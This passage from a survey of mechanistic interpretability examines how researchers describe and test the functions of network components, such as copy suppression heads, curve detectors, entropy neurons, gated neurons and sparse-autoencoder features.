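The main test deletes everything the head does except copy suppression and measures how much of its effect remains, using the recovery score from the previous section. The experimenters changed the head's output in two ways:

1. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the output that lies along that token's own output vector, and only if it was negative.
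2. They mean-ablated what the head writes from all but the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position.

Together these changes preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. At the 1% of positions where ablating the head changes the output most, they preserved 88.1%.

The test is weaker than a complete replacement because the head's own weights still determine how much attention each remaining token gets and how strongly the head suppresses it. In another experiment, McDougall and colleagues left the output alone and recalculated the attention from the hypothesis. The attention score for each earlier token depended only on how strongly the residual stream pointed along that token's output vector.

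| What the experimenters kept of head 10.7 | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only the suppression of attended tokens | 81.1% |
| Only the output from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Full output, with attention recalculated from predictions | 25% |
| The same, with related words and two fitted constants per token | 61% |

The 95.2% figure shows that the head's effect comes almost entirely from tokens that the model is predicting. The 25% and 61% figures show that the simple rule is a poor predictor of how much attention those tokens get.

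The 76.9% also depends on the measure, which compares whole probability distributions. Scoring the average change in loss instead gives 82%, but scoring the average *size* of the change, so that gains and losses can't cancel out, gives only 45%. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% when restricted in the same ways, although none scores as high as head 10.7. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of copy suppression, and 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if other heads scored near zero.

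### The unexplained part of the query

Keeping only the part of the residual stream along the predicted token's output vector often reduced the head's attention to that token considerably. If the head simply read off the predicted token, its query should depend mostly on that part. In the indirect object task, the head's attention depended slightly more on the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the correct name's vector than on the part along it.

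McDougall and colleagues could not say what this perpendicular part represents. It probably doesn't belong to a separate function, because on text where one part mattered more, the other usually mattered more too, and in the indirect object task the name movers supply both. When the recalculated attention failed badly, the head had usually attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the rule missed cases of copy suppression involving names. McDougall and colleagues also leave open exactly when and how strongly the head suppresses a token.

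In Craver's terms, the contextual description of head 10.7 is that it restrains the model from repeating words too confidently. We also have most of an isolated description, since we know roughly what the head writes when it attends to a given token. The constitutive description is good for the OV weights but incomplete for the QK weights, because nobody can yet say what one of their main inputs is.

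None of this explains why head 10.7 developed. McDougall and colleagues suggest it may have formed to reduce overconfidence, to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or to counter a side effect of using the same vectors for input and output. They stress that the reason a head forms may differ from its main benefit in the finished model. This is the distinction between Millikan's historical functions and Cummins's role functions, and the evidence here concerns only the head's role.

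### Copy suppression in other models

The 2023 version of *Copy Suppression* studied one head, while the 2024 version describes a pattern in several families of models. In GPT-2, Pythia and other models with up to about 6 billion parameters, the heads that suppressed the right name in the indirect object task tended to be the same heads that suppressed repeated random tokens. The same operation explains both behaviours, but someone who studied only one of these tasks might have described the head's function as specific to that task.

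Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also contain copy suppression heads, such as 26.28 in the smaller model and 30.24 in the larger one. Their direct effects are much weaker, perhaps because models with more heads divide copy suppression among them. Some suppress copying on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens. In the indirect object task, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that help and heads that hurt, so they may solve it differently. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in any of these larger models, so the detailed account applies only to GPT-2 small.

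### A head that avoids its own token

An analysis of the QK weights can explain more when a head's inputs are simpler, as they are for head 1.5 of GPT-2 small. This head attends from each word to other words of the same kind, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue", but not to the same word, even if it occurs several times. If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the marker at the beginning.

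A 2025 analysis started by mean-ablating the head's inputs. Removing position information or the earlier attention layer's output made almost no difference. Only the token's initial vector and the output of the first layer of neurons mattered. Since both depend on the token alone, one can calculate the head's attention scores for every pair of tokens without running the model on any text.

Avoiding oneself while favouring one's relatives sounds difficult for a single matrix, since nothing resembles a word more than the word itself. The solution depends on the symmetric part of W_QK, which alone reproduces the behaviour. For a token vector x, the score that a token gives itself is

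x · W_QK x = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)²

where the p_i are perpendicular directions and the λ_i, the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, say how much each direction adds. A negative λ_i lowers the score of any token with itself.

Suppose one direction, with λ = 1, represents being an animal, and another, with λ = −1, distinguishes animals from each other. Let "cat" be (1, 0.5) and "dog" be (1, −0.5). The score of "cat" with itself is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while its score with "dog" is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A pair of words therefore scores higher when both are animals, but lower when both are the same animal.

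In the analysis, 33 of the head's 64 eigenvalues were negative. That count is weak evidence by itself, because about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix would also be negative. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero, or reversing their sign, was a better test. Either change raised each token's score with itself, while related words continued to match.

This is a good constitutive description of half of the head, because it explains how the weights produce the attention pattern without an unexplained input like the one in head 10.7. But it leaves out what the head writes after attending to "dog" (the output half of the isolated description) and what the rest of the model does with the result (the whole contextual description). The test of the eigenvalues could not supply either, because it recalculated the attention scores and did not measure the model's predictions.

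### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

An even more demanding way to test an account of a component is to build the component from it. Researchers did this for a group of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in layer 3b, each of which responds to curves facing a particular way.

"Curve Detectors" distinguishes four things that "this neuron detects curves" might mean. The first is that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that accompanies curves. The second is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it has no other function. The fourth is that the ten curve-detecting neurons together cover all orientations.

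Most of their tests concern neuron 379, one of the ten. They generated images to make it as active as possible and always got curves. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations. Strong activations nearly always went with curves, but these are very rare. The neuron is active on 11% of patches, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases.

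Weak activations have little effect on later layers, so Cammarata and colleagues weighted each case by the size of the activation. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the weighted total. They attribute the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that the sorting had missed, and for many patches they could show which faint curve had excited the neuron. This explanation is reasonable, but treating every exception as a missed curve would be risky as a general policy, because no exception could then count as evidence against the claim that the neuron detects curves.

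Drawn images avoid the problem because the experimenter knows what is in them. Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and filling made little difference. Angles excited the neuron less than curves did, and its response increased as the angles became rounder. However, some barely visible changes to a curve changed the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is less reliable than the label suggests.

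In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out how earlier layers produce these responses. Detectors of small edges feed line detectors, which feed detectors of simple curves, which feed the neurons in layer 3b. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from detectors of shapes that lie along the curve it detects. All ten neurons are wired in the same way but for different angles, so someone who understands one nearly understands the others.

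The researchers then wrote a short program that filled in the weights of a new network according to this plan, without copying them from InceptionV1. The new network had five layers and about 50,000 weights. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's curve neurons did.

Unlike in the test of head 10.7, nothing from the original remained, so the match is strong evidence that the researchers had understood a way of detecting curves. It does not prove that InceptionV1 detects them in exactly this way, since another design could produce similar responses. The rebuilt detectors also lacked the natural ones' robustness to changes in colour and texture, so they reproduce how the neurons respond to shape but not the generality that *Curve Detectors* had claimed for them.

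The curve detectors have the most complete constitutive description of these cases, and the drawn images provide a detailed isolated description. The contextual description has little detail. Later layers build spirals and the outlines of objects, presumably from curves. However, the comparison with the artificial neurons measured activations, not how well the network classified photographs. Putting the artificial neurons into InceptionV1 and measuring its accuracy would test whether their differences from the original neurons affect classification.

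Neuron 406 in the next layer, 4a, shows why context can matter even for a label. It looks like a curve detector that also responds, confusingly, to two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a tilted circle detector.

The ten neurons also do not fully account for curve detection in this network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined the network's early layers using learned features, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things had seriously hindered the original project. It found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features.

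### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Training penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they did nothing useful. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because raising their activation changes the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It was unclear how the neurons did this.

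Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these neurons work through the rescaling of the final vector. Let r be the final vector and σ the measure of its size by which the model divides it. Apart from some constants, the logits are W_U r / σ. Now suppose a neuron adds a vector v that the output matrix nearly ignores, so that W_U v ≈ 0. If the size of the vector becomes σ′, the new logits are

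W_U (r + v) / σ′ ≈ (σ / σ′) × (W_U r / σ)

Every logit is multiplied by the same factor, which is less than 1 if v makes the vector larger. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between their logits shrink and the model becomes less confident. For example, if only three tokens are possible and their logits are 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the vector doubles in size, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%.

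This requires directions that have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found roughly a dozen in GPT-2 small, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in them. It is surprising that such directions exist, because the output matrix turns 768 numbers into about 50,000 logits, so every direction would seem to be needed.

To confirm the mechanism, they mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random ones, each in two ways. In one version the model rescaled the final vector as usual, and in the other they held σ at its original value. For the random neurons, the effect on the loss did not differ significantly between the two versions. For the entropy neurons, holding σ fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

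Direct logit attribution would therefore make entropy neurons look unimportant, because it holds the rescaling fixed and these neurons act by changing it. Someone studying name copying could ignore a head's effect on the length of the residual stream vector, but changing that length is an entropy neuron's main effect.

The strongest example is neuron 11.2378. It makes the model less confident, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly assigns a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduces the resulting loss.

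Stolfo and colleagues also tested the model on repeated text, where it becomes very confident, by giving it 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again. When they prevented neuron 11.2378 from rising above its average activation on the first half, the entropy on the second half fell by up to 70%. They then made induction heads attend to the first token of the text, where heads often attend when they are inactive. Doing this to head 5.1 substantially lowered the neuron's activation, and including heads 5.5 and 6.9 lowered it further, nearly to its level on the first half.

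The model contains at least two components that limit overconfident repetition. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a particular token, while neuron 11.2378 reduces the model's confidence in all tokens.

The contextual description is the best part of this account. It is also clear what the neurons write and how the output matrix and the rescaling turn it into lower confidence. What activates the neurons is much less clear. The experiment on repetition identifies one source of input for one neuron, but there is no general rule for when the neurons activate, so the isolated description covers the output but leaves out much of the input. The constitutive description has the same gap, because it explains the output weights but not the input weights.

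Similar neurons exist in other models, including Pythia, Gemma and a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, though their effects vary.

Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them, neuron 23.417 in a small Pythia model, brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, which usually makes the model less confident. It does this by promoting rare tokens, because on average the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Someone who knew only that the neuron promotes rare tokens could easily conclude that it moves predictions away from the overall frequencies.

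### Gated neurons

The neurons in most recent language models are more complicated than those in GPT-2. They have two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_in, and multiply the results. With x for the rescaled residual stream, such a neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Swish is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Since w_in · x can be positive or negative, the neuron can add w_out to the stream or subtract it.

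Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify these neurons by whether they write in a direction that they also read. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is −1 if they point in opposite directions, and count anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly perpendicular. This gives six classes:

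| | w_out aligned with w_gate, in either direction | w_out roughly perpendicular to w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| w_out similar to w_in | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| w_out opposed to w_in | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_out roughly perpendicular to w_in | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional versions, the gate detects something else. Suppose w_in and w_out both represent the word "review" and w_gate represents the expectation of a verb. The neuron then strengthens an existing prediction of "review", but only when a verb is likely to come next. In a proportional change neuron, w_in and w_gate swap roles, so if the gate detects "review", the neuron adds or removes "review" depending on whether a verb is likely. An orthogonal output neuron writes something unrelated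 to either input.

The sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out doesn't matter, because reversing both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

This method needs only the weights, so Gerstner and Schütze could classify every neuron in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of the neurons write in a direction that they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about 50% do. More than 80% of those neurons are of the conditional enrichment type. In all 12 models, enrichment is common in the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tend towards depletion. The pattern is roughly reversed in GPT-2, which has ordinary neurons, with depletion mostly in earlier layers.

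The match between what a neuron reads and what it writes is seldom exact. A cosine of 0.5 is far higher than expected for two random directions in a space of this size, but it still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A neuron of this kind might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers add related facts to the representation of a subject, a step that other researchers had identified as occurring early in factual recall.

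Perpendicular input weights can detect the same thing. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron can therefore check for one concept in two ways and be strongly active only if both checks succeed, which Gerstner and Schütze call *double checking*. Neuron 28.9766 in OLMo-7B, another open model, double-checks for "well", and the strongest example they found was on "Oh" in a text that continues with "well". Its weights make it a conditional enrichment neuron, but both of its inputs concern the same word.

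Neuron 31.9634 in the same model is a harder case. It is a depletion neuron for the word "again", but it can *strengthen* the prediction when the model slightly favours "again". The gate's input is then slightly negative, and Swish gives a small negative output for such inputs, about −0.27 at −1. Multiplying this by a positive w_in · x makes the activation negative, so the neuron subtracts w_out. Since w_out points away from "again", subtracting it adds "again". Researchers had often treated such curves as equivalent to ReLU, and they would have missed this effect because ReLU gives zero for negative inputs.

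So a class name describes how a neuron's weight vectors relate to each other, not necessarily what the neuron does on a given text. The method gives the outline of an isolated description for every neuron in a model. It shows whether the output resembles the input but not what either represents. To find that out, Gerstner and Schütze had to examine the nearest words and the texts that activated the neuron most. They did this in detail for six neurons in the last layers, which they chose because they expected them to be interpretable.

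The classes come directly from the weights, so they also give part of a constitutive description. The contextual description is missing. Gerstner and Schütze propose that enrichment neurons build up information and that depletion neurons remove what the next prediction doesn't need, but they leave the ablations that would test this to future work.

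## Components with several functions, or none of their own

Many neurons are *polysemantic*: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons, heads and whole layers are poor units for dividing up a network. If so, "the function of this component" may refer to several things or to nothing in particular.

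### Three features in two numbers

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is seldom active. Suppose a network has to record whether a text mentions cats, chemistry or cricket, but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each topic its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

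- cats: (1, 0)
- chemistry: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cricket: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later component reads a topic by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that topic's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Topics in the text | Stored vector | Cats reading | Chemistry reading | Cricket reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cats and chemistry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
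| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right when a text has one topic, too weak when it has two, and useless when it has three. If each topic appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with at least one of these topics have more than one. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only a few errors.

The first of the two numbers is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both other topics, so we cannot say what it represents without mentioning the second. A neuron that reads the direction (0.5, 0.87) is equally active for cats and for chemistry. "Detects cats or chemistry" would accurately describe that neuron in isolation, but the network may never treat those two topics alike.

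The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. For example, a layer of two neurons would be polysemantic without superposition if it stored two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would respond to both features, even though the layer has room to give each feature its own neuron.

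### A head with three behaviours

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear example of a polysemantic head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had shown that this head helps to measure the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the pieces of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

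When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They use such plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, an odd limit that the attention patterns had not revealed.

A head can combine jobs more easily than a neuron can. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so later components need input from other neurons to distinguish between its meanings. Luger and colleagues count that as superposition, a broader use of the word than the post's. A head can write in many directions, so its output alone can be enough to distinguish between its jobs.

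Most attention heads may be polysemantic. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the learned features associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads that might have a single task. The other 90% or so seemed to have at least two. To check this without learned features, the experimenters built a dataset for each of two tasks attributed to head 10.2 and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. This establishes where both tasks are located, but a single operation could serve both.

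### One operation in two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a case where a single operation seems to serve two tasks. In GPT-2 medium, they compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. In a typical prompt for the second task, the model is given a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the pencil's colour. Using path patching, they found 32 important attention heads across the two tasks, 25 of which were important in both.

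In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later "mover" heads copy a word to the output. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these two steps. In the task with names, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In the task with colours, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the movers towards its colour. When the experimenters stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

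In both tasks, the isolated description of a mover head is that it copies the token it attends to. Its contextual descriptions differ because the head supplies a recipient in one task and a colour in the other. The head therefore has one function if "function" means the capacity, and two if it means the role that picks out the capacity, an ambiguity that Craver found in Cummins. The line-length head differs because even its isolated description needs three separate clauses.

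Two heads can also perform the same operation with opposite effects on a task. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, much as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. In the task with names, head 19.1 helps its model because it attends to the repeated name, while head 10.7 hinders its model because it attends to the right name.

Head 19.1 is nearly inactive in the task with colours, and the inhibition heads spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This increase is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the intervention itself supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads, which the experimenters had not altered, is better evidence. These heads attended less to the wrong colours and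 contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the account of the task with names predicts.

Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap in this way. Merullo and colleagues note that the known circuit for deciding which of two numbers is greater shares almost nothing with the one for identifying indirect objects. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reasonably concludes that researchers should not assume either that components are reused in a new setting or that they aren't.

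### Labels from a single task

Researchers renamed head 10.7 when they looked beyond indirect objects, and Luger and colleagues describe a similar case. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 had become known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. Yet none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and they included dialogues and a text-classification prompt.

In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head always copied content from the token it attended to. It seemed to choose tokens that the model had marked as relevant to the text the model was about to write. The learned features for "relevant" differed from one kind of text to another and were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general operation, but they are not sure, partly because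 they cannot yet state it precisely enough to test it on every example.

A description can also pass a strict test and still cover only part of what a head does. Another head in the same model seems to attend to whatever does not belong with the current word. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "*five cities* are all cities in *country*", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. But when they went back to ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples had no odd one out, and some weren't about places.

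### Learned features as units

If heads and neurons are the wrong units, one remedy is to learn better ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations z_i, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h from one fixed vector d_i per feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ Σ_i z_i d_i + b_dec

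Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Given many texts about cats, chemistry or cricket, training should ideally recover the three directions from the two numbers.

The new unit is a direction in the model's activations, together with a rule for when it is active. Asking what such a unit does is awkward because a direction does not transform anything. Sharkey and colleagues object that these dictionaries divide up the model's activations but not the mechanisms that work on them. A claim about function would have to be about the components that write or read the direction.

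A *transcoder* comes closer to explaining function. Like the second network used to build attribution graphs, it predicts the output of a layer of neurons, so each of its features reads one direction and writes another. "Adds 'Texas' when 'Dallas' is present" has the form of a functional claim, but it describes an operation in the transcoder that the model may not perform.

Both methods lose information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model did only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary for a layer also takes a lot of computing power to train, because it usually has more parameters than the layer.

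In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list five requirements for a good dictionary of features: each feature stands for one concept, each concept has one feature, no concept is missing, no feature goes unused, and only a few features are active at a time. They tested hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Averaging over all features can therefore make a dictionary seem more useful for explaining a particular output than it is.

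### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the model's weights instead, developing an approach that Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far its input points along v_c and writes that amount along u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on each input. Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces should not change the output much. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

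Bushnaq and colleagues applied this decomposition to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total, but only 205 on an average token. To measure what it misses, they asked how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss as the decomposed version.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
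|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the one for GPT-4's dictionary, although that dictionary replaced activations at only one layer and this decomposition covers the whole model. Some combinations of pieces cannot be removed without harming the output. In a search for a harmful combination, the output diverged from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160.

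In a first comparison, the pieces gave a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than transcoders. They had no clear advantage when both methods were trained on the same objective, though transcoders adapted less well to tests they had not been trained for.

The pieces are parts of the model's own weights, so a claim about what one of them does is a claim about the model. Many also respond to recognisable subjects. One piece of the query weights in the second layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and a piece of the key weights responds to "it". Together they detect "it" followed by such a verb. Neither could do this alone, since an attention score requires both a query and a key.

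Every query and key piece in that layer has weight in more than one attention head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the heads share computations, because a piece might matter in only one of those heads. They also analysed three attention behaviours in detail and concluded that the model distributes them across heads.

### Training networks that are easier to divide

Researchers can also train a network so that its own parts make better units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The units are still neurons and channels, but each has only a few connections. On 20 simple tasks with Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

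The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These claims about the functions of single components are simple enough to check connection by connection.

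Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this to predict, correctly, that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

Even in the quotation-mark circuit, some parts may have other functions. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. On the full range of training text, some nodes kept exactly the same interpretation but others did not.

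Gao and colleagues call models with sparse weights "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making the weights sparser makes a model of a given size less capable, and the method is hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues have early results on training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer, so that the sparse model could replace the ordinary one in an explanation.

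*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. But a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so choosing the smallest unit does not guarantee that it has a single role.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose changing the hardware as well. Their units would exchange less information than the parts of present networks, and each would compute something more complicated. They argue by analogy with decision trees and similar models, which are easier to interpret because they seldom combine many variables at once. They also cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which penalising long connections during training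 made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

The proposal would make it easier to say where something happens. It might not make a unit's function easier to state, because a more complicated unit needs a longer description. Seet and colleagues acknowledge that biological neurons compute functions that do not fit human mathematical descriptions well.

### Different dictionaries, different features

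Learned units would be more convincing if every reasonable method found the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and indivisible, and gives evidence that learned features are not canonical.

They first compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure" with no counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

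Features in a larger dictionary can be combinations of simpler ones, so a larger dictionary is not simply a more complete one. For example, six features can describe three shapes that each come in three colours, using one feature for each shape and one for each colour, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. Training rewards having few active features, so a large dictionary may contain a feature for "blue square" but no separate feature for "blue".

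Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the split is far from exact.

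Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and the functions they find depend on that choice. With the six-feature dictionary they might ask what "blue" contributes to the output, but the nine-feature dictionary has no such unit. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their weight decomposition is less sensitive to this choice. When the number of available pieces varied eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A stable count does not by itself show that each run found the same pieces.

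### Features that change while their subspace recurs

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

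Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tend to be active less often and to respond to details such as fragments of words. More training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8% but no further. One older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

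Individual unstable features seldom reappeared in other runs, but the subspaces they spanned did. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the same region of activation space differently, as two people might draw grids at different angles on the same map.

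An experiment with artificial activations showed that features can be unstable across runs when they lie in a single plane. The activations were made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in such a plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

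The unstable features' subspace is also large. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the residual stream's, which would be more than 450 dimensions in GPT-2 small. A subspace that size may be reproducible, but it is too big to have a function that anyone could state in a sentence.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Most of the stability disappeared, but automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Even when a unit has a plausible description, then, researchers still need to check that it reappears.

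Something similar can happen with attention heads. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues, along with work by Merullo and colleagues, as evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. Suppose one head copies names halfway through training and another has taken over by the end. "This head copies names" would be true of the first head only for a while, but "some head copies the name that the model has not suppressed" would be true throughout. The more general claim would be a better guide to other versions of the model, though someone editing a particular version would get more use from knowing which head copies names in it.

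### What a function belongs to

Some researchers still find single components useful when tests support them, as with the curve detectors that researchers rebuilt by hand. Hu and colleagues also mention a 2020 study in which David Bau and colleagues found interpretable neurons in a network and changed its behaviour by manipulating them. Luger and colleagues expect heads to be harder to interpret than the ideal units of attention would be, but they study heads for now because nobody yet knows what those units look like.

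Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They advise researchers who find a selective neuron to check whether the rest of the population can do the same computation without it, and those who find a pattern across a population to check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it. Leask and colleagues are more pragmatic and advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

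In both cases, a researcher could rescue any functional claim that fails a test by redrawing the unit's boundaries. For the new unit to count as an improvement, the claim about it should also make correct predictions on inputs that weren't used to choose the unit.

A more radical view is that functions belong to groups of components or to subspaces, and that a single part has a function only through its contribution to one of these. When two people carry a sofa, "holds up the left end" describes one person's contribution, which makes sense only because someone is holding the other end. The post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes how attention heads could work this way. In its small artificial model, what the model should copy from one word depends on other words, so several heads attending to different words have to produce the result together.

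Luger and colleagues suspect that large language models also contain behaviours that can be understood only by looking at several heads together, but they know of no confirmed example. The three behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues studied come close to being examples, though in a much smaller model.

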